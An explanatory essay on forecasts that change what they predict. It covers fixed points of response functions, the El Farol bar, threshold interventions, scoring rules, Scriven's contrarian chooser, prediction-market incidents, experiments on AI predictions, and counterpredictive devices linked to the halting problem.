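# Forecasts with no self-consistent value: contrarian subjects, threshold reactions and what a predictor should report

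## How an announced forecast can rule out its own accuracy

A forecast about people can change what they do, because they read it and act on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of drivers leaving a concert. A navigation app shows a country road as the fastest way home, many of the drivers take it, and it stops being the fastest. That forecast is self-negating, meaning that announcing it makes it false. A report that a bank is about to fail can instead become true because depositors who believe it withdraw their money. Economists and sociologists have argued about such cases since the 1920s. Machine-learning researchers took them up in 2020 under the name performative prediction, meaning prediction that influences what it predicts.

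A forecaster can often repair a self-negating forecast by allowing for the reaction in advance. If news of a clear road would draw extra cars, a traffic app can announce a somewhat busier road and be right. But in some situations, whatever value the forecaster announces, the reaction to it makes it wrong, even if the forecaster knows exactly how everyone will react.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that all economic forecasting had this defect, because any forecast with enough authority would set off economic activity that made it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, describe the regress behind this pessimism. The forecaster adjusts the forecast for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the adjusted forecast and makes it wrong too, and the cycle repeats endlessly.

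Let f be an announced forecast, and let the response function R give the outcome R(f) that follows once people have heard it. A forecast is self-consistent if R(f) = f, meaning that it stays accurate after its announcement. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of R, and the regress has a way out when one exists. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) sets up the problem in the same way.

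R already includes any doubts people have about the forecaster. If half the public ignores the announcement, the outcome depends less on f, and the self-consistent value may move. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know R, including how widely people will believe the announcement, and that this is hard enough that the forecaster may never find a self-consistent value even when one exists. The examples below assume the forecaster knows R perfectly.

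### The crowded bar

The best-known example is based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide independently each week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people go, so each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 and stays at home if they expect more.

Nobody announces a forecast in Arthur's version. The people know only the attendance in past weeks, and each makes a private guess. But Arthur noticed what would happen if they all guessed alike: if everyone believes that few will go, everyone goes, and if everyone believes that most will go, nobody does. One public forecast that everybody believes has just this effect. Arthur leaves open what people do when they expect exactly 60, so suppose that they stay at home. Then:

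R(f) = 100 if f is below 60
R(f) = 0 if f is 60 or more

A forecast of 30 brings 100 people, and so does a forecast of 59. A forecast of 60 brings nobody. Since the only attendances that can ever occur are 0 and 100, only those two forecasts have any chance of being right, and a forecast of 0 fills the bar while a forecast of 100 empties it. No forecast is self-consistent. (The supposition about 60 matters here. If a forecast of exactly 60 left people indifferent, and 60 of them happened to go, it would come true.)

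The same bar works fairly well when no forecast is announced. In computer experiments, Arthur gave each of the 100 people a handful of rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and had each person follow whichever of their rules had recently been most accurate. Average attendance converged on 60. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 and about 60% predicted fewer, though the rules in each group kept changing. Attendance settled at a reasonable level because people's predictions differed, and a single forecast that everyone trusted would remove those differences.

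The reaction can instead be gradual. Suppose 100 people are numbered from 1 to 100 by how large a crowd they can tolerate, and each goes only if the forecast is below their own number. A forecast of 30 then brings everyone from 31 to 100, which is 70 people, and in general a forecast of f brings 100 − f. A higher forecast still always means a smaller crowd, but a forecast of 50 is accurate because it brings exactly 50 people.

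In this example, Grunberg and Modigliani's regress can occur even though a forecast of 50 would come true. Suppose the forecaster starts at 30, sees that the outcome would be 70, corrects the forecast to 70, sees that the outcome would then be 30, and corrects it back. The corrections alternate between 30 and 70 forever. Endless correction is a sign of a bad search method, and it can happen whether or not a self-consistent forecast exists.

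### Continuity, and three ways to lose what it guarantees

In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, showed that the gradual bar is one case of a general result. If outcomes lie in a bounded range and R is continuous (has no jumps), a self-consistent forecast always exists. If the range is 0 to 100, then R(0) is at least 0 and R(100) is at most 100, so R(f) − f is zero or positive at f = 0 and zero or negative at f = 100. Because R(f) − f is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in the range, and at that point R(f) = f.

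Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a drawing exercise. If you draw a square with its diagonal, then join a point on the left edge to a point on the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, the line must touch the diagonal.

The theorem refutes Morgenstern's claim that the reaction must always spoil the forecast, but it gives little assurance about real economies, where a forecast has to work across many circumstances and rests on particular data. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

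A jump in R is the simplest way to lose the guarantee of a self-consistent forecast. At El Farol, the response is 100 for every forecast up to 60 and 0 for every forecast above it. The graph of R runs along the top of the square and then jumps across the diagonal without touching it, so no forecast equals the response it produces.

The guarantee also fails if the forecaster has to name one of two options and the subject always takes the other, as a person set on defying predictions would. Then R(yes) = no and R(no) = yes, and there is no value between yes and no at which the forecast and the outcome could match.

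Whole-number outcomes can have the same effect in a milder form. If each person in the gradual bar example instead goes when the forecast is below *or equal to* their own number, a forecast of 30 brings everyone from 30 to 100, which is 71 people. Attendance is then 101 − f for any forecast f from 1 to 100, and 100 for a forecast of 0. A forecast of 50 brings 51 people, and a forecast of 51 brings 50. The equation f = 101 − f has its solution at 50.5, but votes and headcounts are always whole numbers, so the 1954 theorem holds only approximately for them.

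An error of one person would not matter to anyone running a bar, but the forecast at El Farol is always off by at least 40. The size of the smallest possible error therefore matters to a forecaster at least as much as whether a self-consistent value exists.

### The threshold rule

Jumps are common because people and institutions act at cutoffs. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention public schools, which often give extra help to students whose predicted probability of graduating falls below a set level. Some financial contracts take effect when a market price crosses a stated value. These cases share a simple structure, and we can work out exactly when no announced forecast would be accurate.

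Let b be the outcome if nobody acts, and let the action lower the outcome by d, so that it becomes b − d. The action starts when the forecast is at least T, the threshold. Then:

R(f) = b if f < T
R(f) = b − d if f ≥ T

Only two outcomes can occur, so only two forecasts could be self-consistent. Forecasting b is accurate if the forecast does not start the action, which requires b < T. Forecasting b − d is accurate if the forecast does start it, which requires b − d ≥ T, or b ≥ T + d. Both fail when b is at least T and also less than T + d. So no forecast is self-consistent exactly when

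T ≤ b < T + d.

Suppose a road authority opens an extra lane whenever the forecast delay is at least 30 minutes (T = 30), and the lane cuts the delay by 12 minutes (d = 12). No announced forecast can then be accurate if the delay without the extra lane would be at least 30 minutes but less than 42.

| Delay with the lane shut (b) | If the authority forecasts b | If it forecasts b − 12 | Self-consistent forecast |
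|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | lane stays shut, delay 25 | lane stays shut, delay 25 | 25 |
| 35 minutes | lane opens, delay 23 | lane stays shut, delay 35 | none |
| 45 minutes | lane opens, delay 33 | lane opens, delay 33 | 33 |

On a quiet day, the forecast is too low to open the lane, and on a very bad day, the delay stays above the threshold even with the lane open. The forecast rules out its own accuracy on the days in between, when the delay would be above the threshold with the lane closed and below it with the lane open.

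The range in which no forecast can be accurate has width d, the size of the jump. A more effective remedy therefore makes accurate forecasting impossible on more days, while a lane that saved only 2 minutes would rule it out only between 30 and 32 minutes. Changing the threshold moves the range but does not shrink it. With T = 40, the authority could forecast accurately at 35 minutes but not at 45.

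On the 35-minute day, any forecast below 30 misses by more than 5 minutes, because the delay turns out to be 35, and any forecast of 30 or more misses by at least 7, because the delay turns out to be 23. The distances from the threshold to the two possible outcomes always add up to d, so a forecast at the threshold or just below it can keep the error to about half of d or less. The worst case is a threshold midway between the outcomes. This is of little help to an honest forecaster, who could get nearly the smallest error possible by announcing 29.9 minutes but would know that the delay was going to be 35.

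The school example reverses this pattern, because a low forecast triggers action that raises the outcome. Suppose students with forecasts below 60% get extra help, which adds 20 percentage points to their chance of graduating. If a student's chance without help is 55%, a forecast of 55% brings help and raises the chance to 75%, while a forecast of 75% brings no help and leaves it at 55%, so both forecasts are wrong once announced.

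### Jumps in the other direction

In both examples, the reaction to the forecast pushes the outcome away from it. If the reaction instead pushes the outcome towards the forecast, a jump does not rule out a self-consistent forecast. Suppose a club has 20 regulars who always come, and 80 other people who like it only when it is full and come only if the forecast is at least 60. A forecast of 20 brings 20 people and a forecast of 100 brings 100, so both are self-consistent, even though the jump of 80 is as large as any in this section except El Farol's.

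The drawing of the square shows why. The pencil starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. An upward jump cannot carry it from above the diagonal to below, so if the pencil never moves downwards, it must meet the diagonal. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a response on a bounded range that never falls as the forecast rises always has a self-consistent value, however many jumps it has. Heitzig (2026) builds on this theorem in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* and describes it as trading continuity for monotonicity.

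A rising response tends to produce too many self-consistent forecasts. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) consider a newspaper's forecast of a bank run, where the response is smooth and 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. By their formula, announcing 50% makes the true chance 47.6%, and announcing 70% makes it 71.8%, so a newspaper that starts near 60% and keeps correcting its forecast moves away from 60%. Heitzig has a similar example, in which a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true if announced. The predictor can easily be accurate there, but it has to choose between a company that will probably fail and one that will probably thrive, and the question gives it no basis for choosing.

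Palacio-Vera calls the people behind the two patterns "hermits" and "trackers". Hermits do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, while trackers do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. A forecaster has no accurate forecast to announce only if something like a crowd of hermits acts all at once.

### Probabilities, calibration and scoring

Most of the forecasts so far have been point forecasts, which announce a single value or option, such as "70 people will come on Thursday". A probability forecast announces the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 1, such as "the chance that the bar will be crowded is 0.7". For a probability forecast p, R(p) is the chance of the event once people have heard the forecast, and p is self-consistent if R(p) = p.

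An accurate forecast may not exist even when the forecast is a probability rather than a yes or no, because the response to it can still jump at a threshold. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes policymakers who intervene exactly when the announced probability of a bad outcome is above 1/2, and whose intervention always works. No probability is correct in this case, because any forecast above 1/2 makes the outcome impossible and any forecast of 1/2 or less makes it certain.

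Calibration is one of two standard ways of judging probability forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) defines calibration similarly, as closeness between forecasts and average realised frequencies. Calibration is judged over many forecasts, and calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Where it rains on half of all days, someone who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. If a forecaster faces the same response R every day and always announces the same p, the event will happen with frequency R(p), so in this simple case calibration is the same as self-consistency.

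A proper scoring rule is a formula for scoring forecasts one at a time, under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The usual example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 0.7, 0.25 for saying 0.9, and 0.30 for saying 1.

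The guarantee depends on the assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the event, which Boeken and colleagues trace to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. Without that assumption, an inaccurate forecast can get the best score. In the example of the policymakers who step in only when the forecast is above 1/2, a forecast of 0 makes the bad outcome certain and receives the full Brier penalty of 1. A forecast of 1 prevents the outcome and receives the same penalty. The smallest penalty, 0.25, goes to a forecast of exactly 1/2, as Farina and Perdomo note for the same response. A forecaster who wants the best score will therefore announce a probability of 1/2 for an event that is certain to happen after that announcement.

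Writers have proposed several remedies, which the road authority's 35-minute day can illustrate. The authority could issue a randomised forecast, drawn by lot, say between 23 and 35 minutes. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, and Farina and Perdomo study predictors that do this. It could announce a probability, such as the chance of a delay longer than 30 minutes. It could give a range, "between 23 and 35 minutes", which is a set-valued report like those Heitzig develops. It could publish a response schedule, "35 minutes with the lane shut, 23 with it open", which is close to what Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast. Or it could decline to give a forecast.

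## The person who defies any prediction

Some people like to prove forecasters wrong, and no forecast announced to such a person can be accurate. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven made the stronger claim that a clever enough contrarian would be unpredictable even to someone who kept the forecast secret. *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964), which a critic read to a meeting of philosophers in May 1963, replied to this claim before it was in print.

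### Why secrecy might not help

A subject can learn of a forecast without hearing it. Scriven's example is an insurance agent who looks at a man's driving record and turns down his application for collision cover. The man can infer from the refusal that the agent expects him to crash, and he may drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong. Someone who only suspects that a forecast exists can work out what it must be by drawing the same conclusions from the facts the forecaster has.

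Scriven turned this into a proof about a predictor and a chooser with n options, where n is at least 2. He assumed three things about the chooser:

- The choice is free in the ordinary sense. The chooser picks rationally and could carry out any of the options.
- The chooser wants to defy the prediction more than they want any particular option. If the best option is worth 10 to them and the worst is worth 6, then surprising the predictor must be worth more than 4, so that they prefer the worst option unpredicted to the best one predicted. Scriven called such a person "contrapredictive".
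- The chooser knows what information the predictor has, and has the time and means to work out everything it implies about the choice before making it.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the predictor's information is true and implies that the chooser will take option A. The chooser has the same information, draws the same conclusion, and knows that a rational predictor will have drawn it too. The chooser therefore takes another option, which contradicts the supposition. So the information either contains a mistake or implies nothing about which option the chooser will take.

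Keeping the prediction secret does not help against Scriven's chooser, who can defy it without hearing it. Psychologists already accepted that announcing a forecast could spoil it, but they could still make a correct forecast and keep it to themselves. With this chooser, they could not make a correct forecast even in private. A predictor can still succeed by using facts that the chooser does not realise the predictor has. Scriven applied the result even to God, who could know what people will do only by hiding that knowledge from them or by taking away their capacity for defiance.

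An easier way to be hard to predict is to choose at random. If someone picks among n options with a fair die or a quantum device, a predictor will be right with probability 1/n, so adding options helps the chooser. In Scriven's Cold War example, a defender can protect only one city properly and stops an attack there 75% of the time. If the attacker picks at random between two cities, the defender's overall chance of stopping the attack is 37.5%. With five cities, it is 15%.

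The chooser would do better still by working out the prediction and doing something else, because the predictor would then never be right. With n options, the gain over choosing by lot is 1/n of the surprise's value, so it is largest when there are two. But Scriven saw that the chooser often could not use this method. A predictor who knows about the contrarian motive cannot derive any prediction, which leaves the chooser with nothing to work out. The predictor has to guess, and the chance of success is again close to 1/n, about the same as if the chooser had drawn lots.

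### Scriven's answers to objections

An obvious objection is that contrarians are easy to predict, since they always do the opposite of what the predictor expects. Scriven replied that this does not tell the predictor which option they will choose. If a menu has 50 dishes and the predictor expects soup, "not soup" leaves 49. This reply is weak when there are only two options, because "not left" means right. *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), by his critics Lewis and Richardson, gives a better answer on his behalf. The contrarian works out the predictor's final forecast and defies it, however many times the predictor has reversed it.

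Scriven thought a contrarian could defy a forecast of frequencies, such as that a person will turn left 70% of the time, just as easily as a prediction of an individual choice. If the forecast is that they will pick from one half of the options r% of the time, they can do so (100 − r)% of the time, so a forecast of 70% produces 30%. But under this rule a forecast of 50% comes true, as it did in the gradual bar. To escape every statistical forecast, a contrarian needs a rule with a jump in it, like that of the policymakers who step in only when the forecast is above 1/2.

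Another objection is that an onlooker who knows what the predictor will conclude, and knows that the contrarian will defy it, could apparently predict the whole exchange. Scriven answered that this works only if the contrarian does not care about defying the onlooker, or does not know what the onlooker knows. He conceded that a contrarian with n options can defy at most n − 1 predictors at once. With two options, if the predictor says left and the onlooker says right, the contrarian can only choose which of them is correct.

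Scriven also had to answer Simon's 1954 theorem on elections, which suggested that groups, at least, are publicly predictable. He pointed out that the vote may jump when the forecast reaches 50%, because the predicted winner changes there. Suppose a candidate would get 55% of the vote without a forecast, but 10 percentage points of that support would switch to the opponent if a forecast showed the candidate winning. A forecast of 55% then produces a vote of 45%, and a forecast of 45% produces a vote of 55%. These voters need not be contrarians, since they may want their candidate to do respectably without taking office. If only 3 points would switch, a forecast of 52% would come true.

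Other critics said that Scriven had assumed what he needed to prove, because a person could not defy a predictor who knew everything about them. Scriven answered with a demonstration in which someone with no special knowledge guesses whether he will turn his head left or right, tells him the guess, and watches him turn it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds, he has defied every guess, and the chance that none of them matched is 1 in 1,024. The demonstration is convincing about announced forecasts, but it does not show that he could have worked out a secret one, which is the step that Lewis and Richardson attacked.

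### Whether both sides can finish calculating

Scriven's result is interesting only if no improvement to the predictor could prevent its failure. Lewis and Richardson therefore said that the predictor must have perfect knowledge, perfect reliability and enough calculating power to finish the prediction. Scriven did not state this requirement, though he did say that the chooser must be able to finish calculating, because otherwise the chooser could not find out which prediction to defy.

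Each requirement is reasonable on its own, but they affect each other. To predict the contrarian, the predictor has to work through the contrarian's reasoning, which itself reconstructs the predictor's. The more calculation one side does, the more the other side needs. Scriven's argument works only if the two sides can both have enough calculation to finish. Lewis and Richardson called this assumption the Compatibility Premise and said they could find no reason to accept it.

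They drew two diagrams, with the amount of calculation the contrarian can do on the horizontal axis and the amount the predictor can do on the vertical axis. The predictor finishes its calculation in a region towards the top, and the contrarian finishes in a region towards the right. If the premise is true, the regions overlap in the upper right, where both can do a great deal of calculation. If it is false, the regions never overlap, so at least one side always fails to finish. When only the predictor finishes, the contrarian cannot find out the prediction, so the prediction succeeds. When the predictor does not finish, it can only guess, so there is no prediction to defy.

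As a simple example, suppose each side needs more steps than the other has to finish its calculation. A predictor with 2,000 steps can finish against a contrarian with 1,000, and a contrarian with 3,000 can finish against that predictor. But they can't both finish against each other, because each would need more steps than the other.

Lewis and Richardson thought the premise was easy to miss because "both can finish" has two meanings. One, which they accepted, is that a predictor could have enough power against any given contrarian, and a contrarian could have enough against any given predictor. The other is the premise they rejected, that both could have enough against each other.

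This changes what Scriven has proved. Lewis and Richardson granted that for any predictor, there is some contrarian it cannot predict, but Scriven wanted to show that there is some contrarian no predictor can predict. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, just as there is a larger number for any whole number, but no whole number larger than all the others.

Lewis and Richardson also considered a contrarian who can calculate without limit and put off the choice until the calculation is finished. No limited predictor could predict this person's choice. But if the contrarian can be unlimited, so can the predictor, and then neither would ever finish unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all. They denied that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

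Their argument that the premise should be rejected because it leads to Scriven's conclusion is weak, since it will persuade only people who already disbelieve that conclusion. There is a better argument for their position. If the world is deterministic and the predictor has all the facts, those facts imply what the contrarian will do. A contrarian who could work out everything the facts imply about the choice, as Scriven assumed, would reach the true answer and then do something else, which is a contradiction. So nobody in such a world could meet all of Scriven's conditions. A contrarian might know every fact the predictor knows, but could not finish working out their own choice before making it. Scriven's proof is valid, but it does not rule out a correct secret prediction by someone who knows everything.

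### When the predictor announces the forecast

The limits on calculation do not help a predictor who announces the forecast, because the contrarian only has to hear "left" and turn right. Lewis and Richardson accepted that this would happen. No announced forecast is self-consistent, so even a predictor with complete knowledge and unlimited power will be wrong every time.

Most of the remedies do little against a contrarian. Drawing the forecast by lot fails because the contrarian reacts to whichever forecast comes up. If the predictor hides the result until after the choice, the forecast will be right with probability 1/n for n options, no better than a blind guess. Naming a set of options works only if the set contains all of them, because otherwise the contrarian can choose one left out. A single choice cannot refute a forecast of 50%, but a predictor who knows that the contrarian will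 respond to "50%" by turning left also knows that 50% is not the real chance.

The predictor could do better with a response schedule, which says that the contrarian will turn right after a forecast of "left" and left after a forecast of "right". The contrarian can refute the schedule only if the predictor then makes a forecast. If the forecast is "left", the contrarian can refute the schedule only by turning left, which makes the forecast correct. This is Scriven's point that someone with two options cannot defy two predictors at once, except that here one predictor has made both statements.

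However, the schedule does not cover which way the contrarian will turn if nobody makes a forecast. The predictor could privately record a forecast of that, and it could be correct as long as the contrarian does not reconstruct it.

### People who read forecasts of themselves

Few people care more about surprising a forecaster than about the choice itself, but many can now read forecasts of their own behaviour. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents for a contract that pays $1 works as a forecast of about 70%. Some markets are about what a particular person will say.

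On October 30, 2025, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase held a call with analysts about its quarterly results. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) described an $84,000 market on Kalshi and Polymarket in which people bet on which words speakers would use. According to the transcript of Coinbase's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said at the end that following the market had distracted him. He then added the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, Blockchain, Staking and Web3" to get them in before the call finished. No one from the company had said any of these words earlier in the call.

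Armstrong later said that this "happened spontaneously" after a colleague posted a link in the chat (S&P Global, 2026). Chester Spatt, a former chief economist of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told S&P Global that it could be market manipulation.

Armstrong showed that he controlled the outcome, but he did not behave like a strict contrarian, who would have said the words that traders thought unlikely and avoided the ones they thought likely. He read out all five words without mentioning their odds. If he would have done the same whatever probability p the market gave each word, then R(p) = 1 for every word. A forecast of 1 is then self-consistent, and traders who knew his plan could have bid every word up to 100% and been right.

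An incident at the White House in January 2026 looks more like defiance. NOTUS's *Prediction Market Sites Are Taking Over Washington* reported that the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, ended a briefing seconds before the 65-minute mark, which people had bet it would pass. A contrarian watching the odds might do this, but so might a speaker who had finished, and NOTUS gave no evidence that Leavitt was following the bets. Speakers will have more opportunities to defy bets. In August 2026, WNYC's *Feds probe 'mention markets' amid White House Kalshi controversy* reported that Kalshi was removing bets on spoken words at sporting events but still allowing them for earnings calls and political events.

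Experiments are more informative about how people usually react. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, describe a 1975 study by Hannah and colleagues in which people took a personality test and then chose repeatedly between pairs of card designs. Partway through, the researchers told them that the test had predicted their remaining choices with low, medium or high accuracy. People in the medium and high groups went against the predictions more often than people in the low group. The researchers had deceived the participants about the predictions, and everyone received the same payment, so no one lost money by defying a prediction.

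Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, found that people would often go along with a prediction even when it cost them money. They told people that an AI had predicted their choice, without revealing the prediction. Each person could take either box B alone or both boxes A and B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the person would take only box B, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. In two studies with 801 people in total, 41% to 45% of those who were told about an AI took only box B, compared with 15% to 26% of those who were told that a random device had decided the box's contents.

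In a later study, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. The predictions were not real, because the AI always "predicted" one box for some people and two for the others. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, even though contrarians could have noticed the pattern and broken it. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but money may explain much of it. The improvement came from the people for whom the AI always predicted two boxes. They kept finding box B empty, so they had a good reason to take box A as well. The other group is better evidence that people go along with predictions. Box B held $3 every time, and they could have had $4 by taking both boxes, but the share who took only box B stayed about the same.

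Gorny and colleagues showed people forecasts of their own choices. They asked 754 people from the US and the UK how much of 200 points, worth £2, they would give to a stranger. A model trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used details such as age and income to predict whether each person would give 0 to 50 points, 51 to 100, or 101 to 200. It was right 62% of the time in testing. One group saw their forecasts before deciding and another did not. In a third group, a human reviewer decided whether people would see them.

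Seeing a forecast did not make people significantly more likely to give an amount outside the predicted range. This test can miss defiance, because someone who defiantly cut their gift from 100 points to 60 would still be in the same range. People who saw a forecast tended to give less, but the largest reduction was among people whose reviewer had withheld the forecast, and they had no specific prediction to defy.

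The exception was people who scored high on reactance, the urge to reassert a freedom that seems under threat. When they saw a forecast, they moved significantly outside the predicted range by giving less. Someone who reacts this way still has a self-consistent forecast, because giving less cannot take them out of the range from 0 to 50 points. Scriven's contrarian would have responded to that forecast by giving at least 51.

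## The machine built to falsify its predictor

A contrarian subject can be a machine. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. Philosophers call such a machine a counterpredictive device, and it can be very simple. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, describes a version in which the predictor presses a red or a green button, and a wire connects each button to the bulb of the other colour.

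The response function is R(red) = green and R(green) = red, so neither announcement is self-consistent. Scriven's contrarian responds the same way when there are two options. But the box has no motives or free will that could explain why the announcements fail, and anyone can open it and see how it works.

Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it could calculate the entire future. If the laws are deterministic, the state of the world this morning already fixes which light will flash at noon. Laplace's intellect should be able to work out the colour and enter it at 11:59, but whichever colour it enters, the other light flashes. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary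 Conditions of Free Will*, gives the predictor complete knowledge of the wiring, as much computing power as it needs, and a warning that the box exists to make it fail, yet it still fails. The puzzle is why a perfect calculator cannot announce something that is already settled.

### Reversing the diagonal

The box is a small case of a diagonal argument. The table compares it with two other boxes, one that always flashes red and one that always flashes green.

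| | Prediction entered: "red" | Prediction entered: "green" |
|---|---|---|
| Always-red box | **red** | red |
| Always-green box | green | **green** |
| Reversing box | green | red |

The entries in bold form the diagonal. Each matches the prediction at the head of its column, so that prediction is true of the box in that row. The reversing box does the opposite of the diagonal entry in each column. It therefore differs from the always-red box in the first column and from the always-green box in the second, and neither prediction is true of it. For a list of any length, even an infinite one, reversing the diagonal produces a row that is not on the list.

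Alan Turing used this method in the 1930s to show that no computer program can solve what is now called the halting problem. To solve it, a single program would have to report correctly, for every program and input, whether that program would halt or run forever.

A table can list every program down the side and their descriptions along the top, in the same order. Each entry records whether the program in that row halts when given the description in that column, so the diagonal records whether each program halts on its own description. If a perfect halting tester existed, a programmer could use it to build a reversing program. This program would take another program's description, run the tester to find that program's diagonal entry, and do the opposite, running forever if the tester answers "halts" and halting if it answers "runs forever".

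But the reversing program is a program too, so it has its own row and column. Where they cross, it would have to halt exactly when it runs forever. That is impossible, so no perfect halting tester can exist. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, calls the two situations structurally analogous, with the tester corresponding to the predictor and the reversing program to the box.

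The liar sentence, "This sentence is false", has the same pattern. If it is true, then what it says is correct, so it is false. If it is false, then what it says is incorrect, so it is true. If we treat the supposed truth value as a forecast, then R(true) = false and R(false) = true, which is the same as the reversing box's row of the table except for the labels.

### Where the likeness stops

The liar sentence has no consistent truth value, but the box always does something definite. When the predictor enters "red", the green light flashes. The prediction "red" is then false and the statement "the green light flashed" is true, so there is no contradiction. According to Ismael, the difference is that the parts of the liar sentence are linked logically, whereas the prediction causes the flash after a delay.

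Another of Ismael's examples is closer to the liar. Someone asks a computer, "Is the answer that you are about to display 'no'?" If it displays "yes", the answer is wrong because the word on the screen is not "no". If it displays "no", the answer is wrong because the word on the screen is "no". There is still a fact about which word appeared. Ismael points out in *The Open Universe* that any other computer could answer the question truthfully, and so could the same computer at another time. The liar sentence differs in that asking another speaker does not resolve it.

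If the question is instead whether the computer will answer "yes", both "yes" and "no" are correct once displayed. Both answers are therefore self-consistent, and the facts give no reason to prefer one over the other.

Ismael borrows a case stranger than the box from the philosopher John Earman, who imagined a rocket that can fire a probe into its own past. If a sensor detects the returning probe, it turns on a safety switch that stops the rocket from firing. The rocket then fires if and only if it does not fire, so no sequence of events is possible unless some part malfunctions. With the box, an ordinary sequence of events is always possible, and the prediction in it is wrong.

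A real halting tester is like the box in this respect. Turing's contradiction arises only if we assume the tester is perfect. A reversing program built around an imperfect tester does something definite. Either the tester gives a wrong answer about the program, or it never answers and the program waits forever.

The cases differ in two important ways, though. The reversing program gets the tester's answer by running the tester itself rather than by being told, much as Scriven's chooser reconstructs a secret prediction. Turing's question also has no time limit. Syrakos observes that anyone can find out what a program will be doing after a trillion steps by running it for a trillion steps. But no method can determine in every case whether a program will *ever* halt. The box flashes at a known time, so the predictor only has to look ahead to that time.

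### Embedded and external predictors

The philosophers Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers revived the puzzle in 2010 by distinguishing two kinds of predictor. An embedded predictor is part of the universe it predicts, as every person and computer is. An external predictor is outside that universe and does not affect it. As Takács describes their view, the paradox arises only with an embedded predictor, a subject who learns the prediction, and a mechanism that makes the subject act against it.

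Their explanation is that an embedded predictor's announcement is a physical event like any other. The earlier state of the world fixes both what the predictor will enter at 11:59 and which light will flash at noon. A correct prediction requires the two to match, which determinism does not guarantee and the box is wired to prevent. An external predictor's forecast is not an event in the universe, so it can match whatever happens. The external predictor can work out that the embedded predictor will enter "red" and that the box will then flash green, and it can correctly predict green.

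If the embedded predictor enters "red" whenever it cannot find a self-consistent answer, anyone who knows this habit, including the predictor, can work out that the green light will flash. But the predictor cannot use this knowledge to enter "green", because the red light would then flash.

Whether the predictor can be right depends on whether its prediction reaches the box, and being outside the universe matters less than these names suggest. Syrakos traces the failure to a demand that the predictor act on the system it is predicting in a way that makes the prediction false. A demon from another universe who reached in and pressed a button would be wrong too, while a person in the same room who said nothing could be right.

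### Whether the halting problem is the cause

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers thinks that even a silent external predictor can fail. According to Takács, Gijsbers argues that such a predictor must use some procedure to derive its forecast from the initial state and the laws. If a machine inside the universe can carry out the same procedure, it can obtain the same forecast and do the opposite, so the predictor fails even though it announced nothing. Gijsbers concludes that the paradox has the same structure as Turing's proof.

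This account works well for predictions that the subject reconstructs, but when there is a deadline it is open to the objection Lewis and Richardson made to Scriven. For any predictor, some machine has time to run the predictor's whole procedure and reverse the result, but it does not follow that one machine can beat every predictor.

Gijsbers's account is less convincing for the two-button box, which does no calculating. Announcing a prediction triggers wiring that makes the prediction false, however the predictor arrived at it, so even a predictor that could solve the halting problem would fail.

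Turing's theorem rules out a prediction method that works for every program, but many programs are easy to predict, as is the box that always flashes red. The theorem therefore does not support the much stronger conclusion that Takács draws from Gijsbers's argument, that no deterministic system can ever be predicted.

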